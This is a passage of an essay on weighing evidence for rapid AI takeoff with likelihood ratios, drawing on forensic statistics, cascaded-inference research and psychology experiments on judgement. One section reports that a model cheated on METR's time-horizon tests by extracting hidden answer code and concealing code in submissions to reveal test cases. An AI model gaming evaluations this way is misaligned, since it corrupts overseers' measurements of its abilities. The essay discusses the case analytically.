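A likelihood can also come from counting how often similar things have happened. Suppose that major laboratories have postponed an important release in about one year out of ten, and that a forecaster expects this to continue under slow diffusion but to double under takeoff (again, the figures are illustrative). To get from a yearly rate *f* to the chance of at least one postponement in *T* years, she needs the compounding formula

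P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ,

which assumes that the rate stays constant and that the years are independent. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. People who take shortcuts may add the yearly risks and get 100%, or average them and get 1%.

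| Period | Probability at 10% a year | Probability at 20% a year | Ratio for takeoff if it happens | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| 3 years | 27% | 49% | 1.8 | 0.70 |
| 10 years | 65% | 89% | 1.4 | 0.31 |

The longer the period considered, the weaker the evidence for takeoff if the indicator occurs, and the stronger the evidence against takeoff if it doesn't. A likelihood is therefore useful only if the period it covers is stated.

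It is hard to decide which past cases are similar enough to provide a base rate. Many economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Those cases can be used to estimate an indicator's likelihood under slow diffusion. Someone who expects takeoff will deny that they are comparable, and there has been no earlier AI takeoff to use instead.

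A simple model can help where there are no precedents. *What Indicators Should We Watch* appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which implies that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as a bottleneck. Suppose that new AI systems make a share *f* of a laboratory's work ten times as fast and leave the rest unchanged. A project then takes (1 − f) + f / 10 of its former time, so project times halve only if *f* is above about 56%. If *f* is equally likely to be anything from 30% to 60% in the steady scenario, and anything from 40% to 80% in the automation scenario, the halving has a probability of 15% under steady progress and 61% under automation. The ratio is about 4. (All of these inputs are illustrative.)

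The forecaster has now replaced two guesses about the audit with guesses about how much of the work AI can speed up, which interviews with the laboratory's staff might improve. But a model can also produce false certainty. If AI makes that work only five times as fast, *f* has to exceed 62.5% for times to halve. The halving then has zero probability under the steady scenario, and the likelihood ratio is infinite, only because the forecaster happened to stop her range at 60%. She should therefore allow for values outside the range.

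### Using ranges

A forecaster who can't settle on one likelihood can give a range. Suppose she puts the likelihood of a reading between 0.3 and 0.6 under takeoff and between 0.2 and 0.4 under slow diffusion. The ratio could be as low as 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 or as high as 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so she doesn't know whether the reading favours takeoff or slow diffusion. Reporting only the ratio of the midpoints, 1.5, would hide this from her readers.

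However, the range from 0.75 to 3 can overstate her uncertainty, because each end of it combines the lowest likelihood under one scenario with the highest under the other. She might be unsure mainly about how strict the auditor will be. A lenient auditor would make the reading more probable under both scenarios, perhaps 0.6 and 0.4, and a strict one would make it less probable under both, perhaps 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio is 1.5 either way. Before combining two ranges, she should check whether the same factor would raise both likelihoods.

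Ranges are also awkward to use. If she can say how probable each value in the range is, she can average them, as she would average over versions, and use the resulting likelihood. The range then makes no difference to her own update, but other people can still use it to judge how far the ratio might move with more thought and whether it is worth arguing about.

### What forensic scientists argue about

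Forensic scientists have faced a similar problem for decades. They have to tell a court how strongly a shoe mark or a fibre supports the prosecution's account over the defence's, often without good statistics, and many of them translate likelihood ratios into words. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes gives this scale in its guideline of 2015:

| Likelihood ratio | Wording |
|---|---|
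| 2 to 10 | Weak support |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong support |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support |

On this scale, the original laboratory audit (a ratio of 4) and the olympiad gold (a ratio of 2) both provide weak support. This label is a useful corrective to how people talk about AI news, but it would apply to nearly every AI reading. A scale for AI indicators would need finer divisions below 10 and could probably do without the top three rows.

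Words avoid suggesting more precision than the expert has, but they can also conceal how the expert arrived at them. In *R v T*, a murder case decided by the Court of Appeal in England in 2010, a forensic expert had told the jury that there was "moderate scientific support" for a match between the defendant's shoes and marks at the scene. He had not disclosed that he based this on a likelihood ratio, calculated partly from national data on shoe sales. The judges held that experts should not use such calculations to form their opinions when the underlying statistics are uncertain and incomplete, and they overturned the conviction.

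The judges reasonably objected to the data. National sales figures are a poor guide to how common such shoes were among the people who might have left marks at a scene like that one. But their remedy seems mistaken to me. An expert who is barred from calculating a ratio still has to judge how probable the marks would be if someone else had made them, or "moderate support" means nothing. The judges could criticise the choice of data only because the calculation had been revealed at the appeal. At the trial, the jury had heard only the expert's verbal conclusion.

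Forensic statisticians also disagree about who should supply the ratio and in what form. Some regard it as the expert's own degree of belief, with the uncertainty already averaged in, so they think the expert should report a single number. Others object that jurors should use their own likelihoods in Bayes' rule, and that the rule doesn't justify simply adopting the expert's ratio. They want the expert to show how the answer changes under different reasonable assumptions. The second group's advice is better for AI indicators, because many people with different assumptions will read them. A published ratio of 2 is hard to use unless the 60% and the 30% appear next to it, so that readers can replace whichever figure they disagree with.

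### Writing the likelihoods down first

All these methods assume that the forecaster doesn't yet know the reading. Suppose Maya has never said which version of takeoff she means. If project times halve, she can point to the early version, which gave that result a probability of 90%. If they don't, she can point to the late version, which also gave that result 90%. Slow diffusion gave the two results 26% and 74%, so she can claim a likelihood ratio of 3.5 to 1 for takeoff in the first case and 1.2 to 1 in the second. The audit supports her view either way because her likelihoods for the two results add up to 180%. If she had fixed the weights of the versions in advance, the absence of a halving would have counted against takeoff by about 1.4 to 1.

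She can do this without being dishonest, because after a quiet year the late version will naturally seem to be what she had in mind all along. The blog post *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Philip Tetlock's 2005 book about political experts, reports how far experts revised their probabilities when events surprised them. Tetlock's "foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required. His "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, moved 19% as far, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction. If the rule required a fall from 60% to 30%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 42% and a typical hedgehog at about 54%.

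An expert can also reinterpret the result instead of the theory. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts about nuclear proliferation and national borders that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had beaten generalists on proliferation. They then rescored the forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. The specialists' advantage grew when they counted Iran as having acquired the bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they counted a nuclear war as having happened by then. The samples were small, but with samples of any size, whoever decides afterwards which events "almost happened" can determine which group scores better.

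Vague questions have a similar effect. Tetlock and colleagues use the *clairvoyance test*, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Some of their own questions failed because people disputed what counted as a formally declared nuclear power. "Will the next model consistently wow people?" fails too. "Will the auditor's 2027 report give a median project time below half of the 2026 figure?" comes close to passing, though it should also specify how it would be resolved if the auditor changes the set of projects.

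A useful record therefore includes the reading, the deadline, who will measure it, and the likelihood under each scenario, along with the versions and weights behind that likelihood and a sentence or two explaining them. Forecasters can revise the record until the reading arrives, as long as they keep the earlier entries. The survey by Karger and colleagues already provides such a record for economic readings in 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey for general readers, proposes using the record to learn whose predictions to trust.

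If Maya thinks of a new version of the scenario after the reading, she can add it, but only with the weight it deserved beforehand. Suppose project times don't halve, and it then occurs to her that laboratories might hide their fastest work from auditors, which would make a disappointing audit 95% probable. If she would have given that version 5% of the takeoff scenario's probability in advance, adding it raises the likelihood of the disappointing audit under takeoff only from 54% to 56%. The new version does little to explain away this result, though it may matter more for later readings.

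Tetlock and colleagues would like rival schools of thought to go further and negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets", in which each side agrees beforehand how much credibility it will lose if it is wrong. They also propose public scorecards to encourage people to honour these bets. That might reduce the backsliding, but it can't help with events that nobody thought to ask about. For those, a forecaster can at best estimate the likelihoods afterwards, disclose that they were estimated afterwards, and trust the ratio less.

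### Are the numbers just invented?

A sceptic may object that these likelihoods are only guesses. No experiment can show that a reading has a 46% probability in a takeoff scenario, because nobody can run a thousand takeoffs and count how many produce it. Putting a number on a guess makes it look like a measurement, and a forecaster who favours one scenario can always choose likelihoods that support it.

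The numbers are invented, or at least judged, and it's better to admit this than to defend them. But the usual alternative is an unstated judgement, which is no less subjective. A commentator who calls a new model "huge evidence" for takeoff has implied that the model would have been much less probable under slow diffusion. Asking her for both probabilities makes her consider whether that is true. She may realise that she has only thought about what she would expect under takeoff. *Bayesian updating in real life* similarly argues that most of the benefit comes from going through the steps, and little from the final number. Even a badly wrong figure gives a critic something definite to correct, as the shoe data did for the judges in *R v T*.

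This reply works for one rough ratio whose author shows her reasoning, but it's much less convincing when someone multiplies many rough ratios together. Suppose twenty readings are uninformative, with true ratios of exactly 1, but a forecaster who favours takeoff scores each at 1.2. Each error is smaller than a deciban, which Good thought was about the smallest change in evidence that people could perceive. The product of the twenty ratios is 38, so she will believe she has found strong evidence. *Bayesian updating in real life* suggests a sensible check. If the total is enormous but no single reading seemed surprising at the time, the numbers are probably wrong.

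The reply fails completely when nobody can describe the scenario well enough to say what would be surprising if it were true. A detective who can't imagine how any of the suspects could have committed a murder has no basis for saying how probable a footprint is if the butler did it. A forecaster who can say only that "everything changes very fast" in a takeoff has the same problem. Asking her for a range won't help, because it would have to run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. She should leave the ratio blank until she can describe the scenario in more detail.

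## What if the reading is unreliable or repeats another indicator?

A forecaster who follows the laboratory audit relies on an auditor's report that the research projects sped up, and auditors make mistakes. Courts have the same problem with witnesses, and the psychologist David Schum worked out much of the mathematics. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin consider a witness who places the defendant at the scene of a crime. The jurors have to judge whether he was there before they can judge how strongly his presence suggests guilt. The testimony and the event are separate pieces of evidence, with different likelihood ratios.

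### From the event to the report

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 under scenario A and 0.2 under scenario B, so observing it directly would have a ratio of 4. The forecaster has only a measurement, which reports the event in 90% of the cases where it happened (the *hit rate*) and in 20% of the cases where it did not (the *false-alarm rate*). All these numbers are illustrative. A report can be either a hit or a false alarm, so its likelihood is the sum of the two probabilities:

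P(report | A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

P(report | B) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

The report's likelihood ratio is 0.76 / 0.34, or about 2.2. The event would have provided 2 bits of evidence for A, but the report provides 1.16.

In general, if the event has probability *a* under A and *b* under B, the hit rate is *h* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, then

report's ratio = [f + a(h − f)] / [f + b(h − f)].

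The top and bottom lines are both averages of *h* and *f*. As long as hits are more common than false alarms, the top line can't be more than *h* and the bottom line can't be less than *f*. The ratio in favour of A therefore can't exceed *h* / *f*, which is 4.5 in this example, even for an event that is certain under A and impossible under B.

A report of an event can't have a higher likelihood ratio than the event itself. Schum and Martin compare a doubtful witness to a telling event with a reliable witness to a weak one, and neither is better in principle. If each step in a chain of reasoning depends only on the one before it, the chain is never stronger than its weakest step.

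The table applies the formula to four sources. The event's likelihood ratio is 4 in the last two columns, but in the final column the event is one-twentieth as likely under each scenario.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Ceiling | Report's ratio if the event has probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 | If it has probabilities 0.04 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
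| 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 22.5 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

Detecting nearly every event makes a source's reports only slightly stronger evidence, while cutting false alarms to 2% makes them much stronger. A source that misses more than half of all events but rarely gives false alarms is therefore better evidence, when it does report something, than one that catches 90% but often gives false alarms. Schum and Martin likewise note that testimony from a witness with poor eyesight who is reluctant to testify can be worth as much as testimony from a sharp-eyed witness who is eager to testify.

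The last column matters most for AI, because the events that would best distinguish the scenarios are often rare. If an event has only a few per cent chance of happening even under the scenario that makes it more likely, most reports of it from a source with a 20% false-alarm rate will be false.

Schum and Martin also allow the source's error rates to differ between the hypotheses. A company might exaggerate more often when progress is disappointing. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1 under A and 0.3 under B, the report's ratio falls to 1.8. If it is 0.1 under A and 0.8 under B, the ratio is 0.9, so the report slightly favours B, even though the report makes the event more probable and the event favours A. The ceiling of *h* / *f* assumes that the error rates are the same under both hypotheses.

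Benchmark scores are reports too, because people use them as evidence of a more general ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect human-level AI to arrive late without expecting low scores. She may think benchmarks are a poor proxy for progress towards it. In the terms used here, she thinks the false-alarm rate is high.

### One model with three time horizons

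In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task at which the model fails half the time, but the model cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software.

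METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the time horizon with these attempts left out and with them counted as successes. To see how this choice affects an inference about growth, suppose a slower trend predicts a time horizon of 16 hours for this model and a faster one predicts 64 hours. The last column assumes a measurement error with a standard deviation of one doubling. The two predictions and the error are illustrative, while the time horizons and intervals are METR's.

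| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 20 to 1 for the slower trend |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 10 to 1 for the faster trend |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 470 to 1 for the faster trend |

The lowest of the three estimates puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considered none of the three robust.

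Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model may have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats skill at finding loopholes as skill at software. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

A forecaster who doesn't know which treatment is right can average the likelihoods, just as she would average over versions of a scenario. If she gives each treatment a one-in-three chance of being right and uses 270 hours for the highest estimate, the ratio is about 1.2 in favour of the faster trend, or less than a quarter of a bit. Averaging the three ratios instead would be a mistake, because the same measurements would appear to support whichever trend she put in the numerator. The average is about 160 with the faster trend in the numerator and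 about 7 with the slower trend there.

METR still had to decide whether Sol was dangerous. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This was sensible for a safety decision, but the conclusion can't be used as new evidence about whether the trend is speeding up, because METR relied on the trend to reach it.

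OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Schum and Martin show that a failure to produce evidence may be at least as informative as testimony. Given OpenAI's right to block conclusions, an outsider who knew that METR had tested a model but saw no report would therefore have some reason for suspicion.

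### Measuring AI research uplift

*AI research uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. An uplift of 2 means research goes twice as fast as it would without AI. Uplift should be one of the best indicators for telling an intelligence explosion from ordinary progress, since an explosion requires AI to speed up its own development more and more.

Nobody can observe the same laboratory working both with and without AI at the same time, so the uplift from AI is always an estimate. Outsiders also see little of the work. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, predicted that the automation of AI research would happen almost entirely out of public view and probably not as a single recognisable event.

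As an illustration, suppose there is a 70% chance of an uplift above 2 if an intelligence explosion is coming and a 5% chance if progress stays ordinary. Observing the uplift directly would give a likelihood ratio of 14. But suppose also that a company announces such an uplift 95% of the time when it is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, because its staff overestimate how much AI helps them. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8.

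The available measures disagree too much to settle how high the false-alarm rate is. In METR's randomised trial, experienced open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled coding speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

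These measures also track different things. Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. The tools also improved between METR's trial and Anthropic's survey, so both results could be right.

### The dispute over 17%

In *AI 2027*, uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the scenario's authors graded themselves, estimated that progress was running at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. Some of the individual grades depended heavily on the standard of comparison. Coding ability, as measured by METR, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's own forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph the group had shared, which contained an error.

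Steve Newman wrote in his essay for Second Thoughts that, by AI Futures Project's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the group had predicted. He considered uplift the most important part of the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland replied that he had misunderstood the figure. They said that when they wrote the scenario, they had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025. AI Futures Project explained to another reader that METR's trial had not yet come out.

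A made-up example shows how a wrong starting point can produce such a figure. Suppose the group predicted that uplift would rise from 1.30 to 1.60, but now thinks it rose from 1.05 to 1.35. Uplift rose by 0.05 from the original starting point, or 17% of the predicted 0.30, but by the full 0.30 from the corrected one.

Kokotajlo said the slope was similar to what they had expected, but the whole line was lower. Lifland instead described the figure as a pace "17% slower" than predicted. That was probably a slip, because it literally means 83% of the predicted pace, which doesn't fit Kokotajlo's account. Newman added corrections to his essay.

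The group's objection is fair if the question is how fast uplift is rising, but Newman also had reason to worry about its level. If AI was contributing less than the scenario assumed, the feedback loop started out weaker, and Lifland agreed that this was a relevant change of mind. The 17% compared one estimate with another, so neither side could settle the matter by looking up the true uplift.

The same people made the forecast, estimated the present uplift and chose how to compare the two, so an error in their view of uplift could affect all three. Their self-grading doesn't seem to have been lenient, though, and Kokotajlo thought they had been "pretty harsh" on themselves.

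### Anthropic's index and its pace

Anthropic's automation index is more regular, but the company produces it itself. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Anthropic reported that its AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Anthropic acknowledged in September that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

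The share of work that AI leads is also different from uplift. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would be only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The index could therefore rise steeply without contradicting Anthropic's finding, also from September, that there had been no sustained doubling of its pace. Someone who took the index as a sign of explosive growth would have been treating a report about AI's share of the work as a report about uplift.

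The finding was soon overturned. In November, Woodhouse reported in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic now acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. METR had reached a similar estimate in its assessment of the company.

A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't show how much of the increase comes from AI. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The essay warns that METR relied on Anthropic's own index of AI capability rather than a better-known public index. Even if the measured speed-up is accurate, the 80% is still a judgement about its cause.

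METR's findings weaken Naam's argument in September that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. But a faster pace at Anthropic doesn't refute his other two arguments, that AI could automate only short pieces of research at OpenAI and that each improvement in AI adds less research speed than the last. Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong and said that better data were needed.

Getting such data may require outside inspectors. InfoCom reports that Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, writing in a personal capacity, want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies. They also want companies to be required to report the share of research they have automated and their rate of progress. If auditors cut the false-alarm rate in the illustrative uplift example from 40% to 10%, the likelihood ratio of a positive report would rise from 1.8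 to 4.9.

### Readings that share a cause

Accurate readings can still mislead a forecaster who counts the same evidence twice. Suppose that record scores in coding and in mathematics each have a ratio of 2 in favour of the automation scenario. Together they have a ratio of 4 only if they are conditionally independent. The general rule is

ratio of both = ratio of the first × P(second | first, A) / P(second | first, B).

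Suppose that, once the coding record is known, the mathematics record has a probability of 0.9 under automation and 0.8 under steady progress. The combined likelihood ratio is then 2 × 0.9 / 0.8 = 2.25. The mathematics record would provide one bit of evidence by itself, but it adds only 0.17 bits to the coding record.

Schum and Martin call this kind of overlap redundancy and measure it as the share of its weight that a reading loses once the other is known. Here the reading keeps 0.17 of its weight, so its redundancy is 1 − 0.17, or 83%. A reading that only repeats another has a redundancy of 100%.

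The mathematics record's absence would be more informative than its arrival. If the coding record arrives, the probability that the mathematics record does not is 0.1 under automation and 0.2 under steady progress. That 2 to 1 ratio against automation cancels the evidence from the coding record. When two indicators usually move together, a forecaster learns more from seeing them disagree than from seeing both occur.

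Benchmarks often overlap because one better model can raise all the scores at once, whichever scenario is true. In the existential risk tournament, multiplying the experts' advantages on four AI results gives about 65 to 1. If the olympiad gold keeps its full weight and each of the other three results is 83% redundant, the product falls to about 6 to 1. The 83% comes from the invented example, but the drop shows how much of the 65 depends on assuming the results are independent.

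Two indicators can be correlated without repeating the same evidence. If both respond to an intelligence explosion, they will be correlated because nobody knows whether one is coming. Their evidence overlaps if they would still move together even when the forecaster knew which scenario was true.

In the grading of *AI 2027*, seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power, so averaging over the predictions gave that subject nearly half the weight. This produced a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred to average within each category first, which gave between 58% and 66%, because computing power was less central to their uncertainty than what AI systems could do with it.

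Forecasting methods can overlap, just as data can. In 2026 Kokotajlo found that extrapolating from time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue gave almost the same date for AI that could replace human programmers, which made him somewhat more confident. But one person had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and they shared a model of how computing power and software would improve. An error in that model could move all three dates together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would have been.

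Dependence between indicators can also make a reading stronger evidence. In the earlier example, halved project times could not distinguish automation from the spending scenario because they were equally probable under both. Suppose an auditor first establishes that the laboratory's computing budget did not grow. A halving might then be 60% likely under automation and 10% likely under spending (illustrative figures), which would raise its likelihood ratio from 1 to 6. This is why METR's attempt to rule out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic is valuable.

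### A second witness to the same event

Two reports of one event overlap even if the people making them have never met. Take the event with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 again, and two sources that each have a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. Assume that their errors are independent. The likelihood that both report the event is

under A: 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.656

under B: 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.194

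The combined ratio is 3.4, so the second report multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Someone who counted each report separately would multiply 2.2 by itself and get about 5, which would be stronger evidence than seeing the event itself. Reports of this event can never favour A by more than 4 to 1, however many sources agree.

A second report adds less the more the forecaster trusted the first. It multiplies the odds by its full likelihood ratio of 2.2 if the first source was uninformative, but by only 1.03 if the first source had a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

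The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained about the reaction to METR's report on Anthropic. He thought people were right to expect faster progress but should have changed many of their forecasts months earlier. He asked whether they had needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about themselves. Readers who had distrusted the companies could reasonably answer yes, but those who had already accepted Anthropic's account had much less reason to change their forecasts because of the report.

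METR's assessment was also not fully independent, since it used Anthropic's data and index. An error in the index could have misled both organisations. However, METR did investigate explanations that Anthropic's headline figures could not rule out.

Schum and Martin tested whether people notice this kind of repetition. They gave 20 students written evidence from 12 invented criminal cases and collected more than 16,000 numerical judgements. When the students gave a single likelihood ratio for each piece of testimony, they tended to give a second witness to the same event as much weight as if the first had not testified. Schum and Martin also asked the same students for the underlying probabilities, including how often each witness would be right or wrong. Ratios calculated from those answers gave the second witness less weight than the first.

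The sample was small, and the researchers could check only whether the students were consistent, because no case had a correct ratio. Still, the detailed questions are easy to adapt. Before scoring a new benchmark record, a forecaster can list the records she already knows and estimate how probable the new one is under each scenario *given that list*.

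## How well do people judge which evidence is diagnostic?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have found several errors related to those made by Schum and Martin's students. People tend to notice how extreme a reading is and how well it fits the hypothesis they have in mind. They pay less attention to how reliable it is and how well it fits the rival hypothesis.

### Asking about only one hypothesis

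Suppose a forecaster knows that a leading laboratory has cut its research staff and that a model has set a mathematics record. She has also learned that the staff cut had a probability of 65% under the automation scenario (an illustrative figure). She can ask for one more number:

- the probability of the staff cut under the steady scenario
- the probability of the mathematics record under the automation scenario
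- the probability of the mathematics record under the steady scenario

Only the first answer would complete a likelihood ratio. In experiments with this structure, most people ask about the other reading instead. Michael Doherty and three colleagues called this tendency *pseudodiagnosticity* in 1979 and considered it wholly irrational. Training in a diagnostic field does not seem to eliminate it. In Kern and Doherty (1982), 83% of 65 senior medical students did not choose the symptom data that Bayes' rule requires.

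The error depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the problem, as Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff also found in 1983. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) reports five experiments with 567 university students. Some had to test a hypothesis, and others had to convince someone else of a hypothesis they knew to be true. The students tended to choose diagnostic information when the task was highly structured, but tended not to when they had to supply the structure themselves. A form with a space for each scenario's likelihood may therefore prevent much of the error.

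Crupi et al. (2009) questioned whether these experiments show a failure of reasoning, and a short calculation supports their doubts. Suppose the two scenarios start at even odds, the readings are conditionally independent, and each of the three unknown probabilities is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The first and third questions then each provide 0.075 bits of expected information about which scenario is true, while the second, supposedly irrational question provides 0.078 bits. The second question is informative because the forecaster already knows that the record happened. If she learns that automation made it almost certain, that favours automation over the rival scenario, under which her best guess for the record's probability is 50%.

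This defence works only if people make a sensible guess at the missing likelihood, but many don't use the likelihood under the rival hypothesis even when they have it. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the US Air Force, includes a draft paper by Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin that demonstrates this. They told 50 Stanford students about imaginary foreign coins. Half the coins landed heads 60% of the time. The other half were a rival type, which landed heads 50% of the time in one version and 25% in the other. The students saw the result of 12 spins and judged which type of coin had produced it.

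| Heads in 12 spins | Rival type lands heads | Likelihood ratio for the 60% type | Correct probability | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 1.2 | 54% | 55% |
| 7 | 25% | 20 | 95% | 65% |
| 10 | 50% | 4 | 80% | 85% |
| 10 | 25% | 1,800 | 99.9% | 90% |

The students mostly responded to the number of heads. With seven heads, changing the rival type made the evidence 17 times as strong, but their median answer rose by only 10 percentage points. With ten heads, the same change made the evidence about 450 times as strong, and their median answer rose by 5 points.

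Neglecting the rival hypothesis can therefore make people too confident or not confident enough. The students were slightly overconfident when the two types of coin were similar, and far too cautious when the types were very different. A forecaster who makes the same mistake will give too much weight to a benchmark record that was likely under both scenarios, and too little to an indicator reading that was very unlikely under one of them.

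A source's false-alarm rate is also a likelihood under a rival hypothesis, that the reported event did not happen. In the experiments in *Pseudodiagnosticity in judgment under uncertainty*, people ignored the false-alarm rate when the hit rate and the base rate were both high. A forecaster is in that position when she already thinks an event is probable and hears about it from a source that rarely misses events. As the earlier examples showed, the false-alarm rate is usually more important than the miss rate.

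### Readings that should change nothing

A reading with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change the odds, but in a 1975 experiment by James Shanteau, such evidence changed people's estimates. One box contained 70% white beads and 30% red, and another contained 30% white and 70% red. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each bead back, and after every two beads asked people how probable it was that the beads came from the mostly white box.

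The first two beads were white, which gives a likelihood ratio of (0.7 / 0.3)², or 5.4, and a probability of 84%. Each of the next two pairs had one white bead and one red bead, which cancel exactly, so the correct answer stayed at 84%. People's average answer was too low after the first pair, at 69.3%, and fell to 64.0% and then 60.6% after the next two pairs, which should not have changed it.

In 1981, Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley reported that when people predicted someone's behaviour, unhelpful details weakened the effect of helpful ones. This is called the *dilution effect*.

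Researchers disagree about what causes the dilution effect. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue from two experiments that an irrelevant detail changes how typical a person seems of a category. A detail that makes the person seem less typical weakens the prediction, while one that fits the stereotype can strengthen it. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to people assuming that a speaker thinks whatever they mention is relevant, and so trying to use it. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* challenges the assumption that people combine the evidence wrongly, using an experiment in which participants judged likelihood ratios directly.

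Typicality can't easily explain Shanteau's bead results. After six draws, the sample was 67% white, which resembles a box that is 70% white more closely than the first two beads did. If only resemblance mattered, people should have become more confident. This also makes the effect on AI forecasts hard to predict. Adding neutral facts to a briefing about one informative measurement might weaken the measurement's influence, or might strengthen it if those facts fit the popular picture of a takeoff.

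Uninformative readings can also make people discard what they already knew. In another experiment from Tversky and Griffin's draft, 40 students judged whether a coin was biased 3 to 2 towards heads or tails. They knew how common each bias was among coins of that kind. Five heads in ten spins favours neither bias, so the correct answer was the prior probability.

| Prior probability of a bias towards heads | Correct answer after five heads in ten | Students' median answer |
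|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 67% | 67% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 22.5% |

A drop from 90% to 60% would be right for a reading that favours the other hypothesis by 6 to 1. The students seem to have treated a balanced sample as a reason to give a balanced answer. When the sample was informative, they still gave too little weight to the prior. Nine heads in ten spins should have raised the probability from 10% to 74%, but their median answer was 85%.

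### Strength and reliability

Tversky and Griffin thought that people are too sensitive to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and not sensitive enough to its reliability. For example, people are impressed by a glowing letter of recommendation and don't discount it enough when the writer barely knows the candidate.

They tested this on 16 Stanford students, who again had to judge whether a coin was biased 3 to 2 towards heads or towards tails, this time with both equally likely at the start. If *h* is the number of heads, *t* the number of tails and *n* the number of spins, then

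weight of evidence for a heads bias = *n* × [(*h* − *t*) / *n*] × log₂ 1.5.

The fraction in brackets is the strength of the sample, and *n* measures its reliability. The draft calls *n* the "weight" of the evidence, which is closer to Keynes's use of the word than to Good's. Because strength and reliability multiply, a weak pattern in many spins can have the same likelihood ratio as an extreme pattern in a few. Each sample in the table has five more heads than tails, so each has a likelihood ratio of 7.6, or 2.9 bits, and the correct answer is always 88%.

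| Heads and tails | Share of heads | Students' median answer | Likelihood ratio implied by that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 100% | 92.5% | 12 |
| 7 and 2 | 78% | 77% | 3.3 |
| 11 and 6 | 65% | 64.5% | 1.8 |
| 19 and 14 | 58% | 60% | 1.5 |

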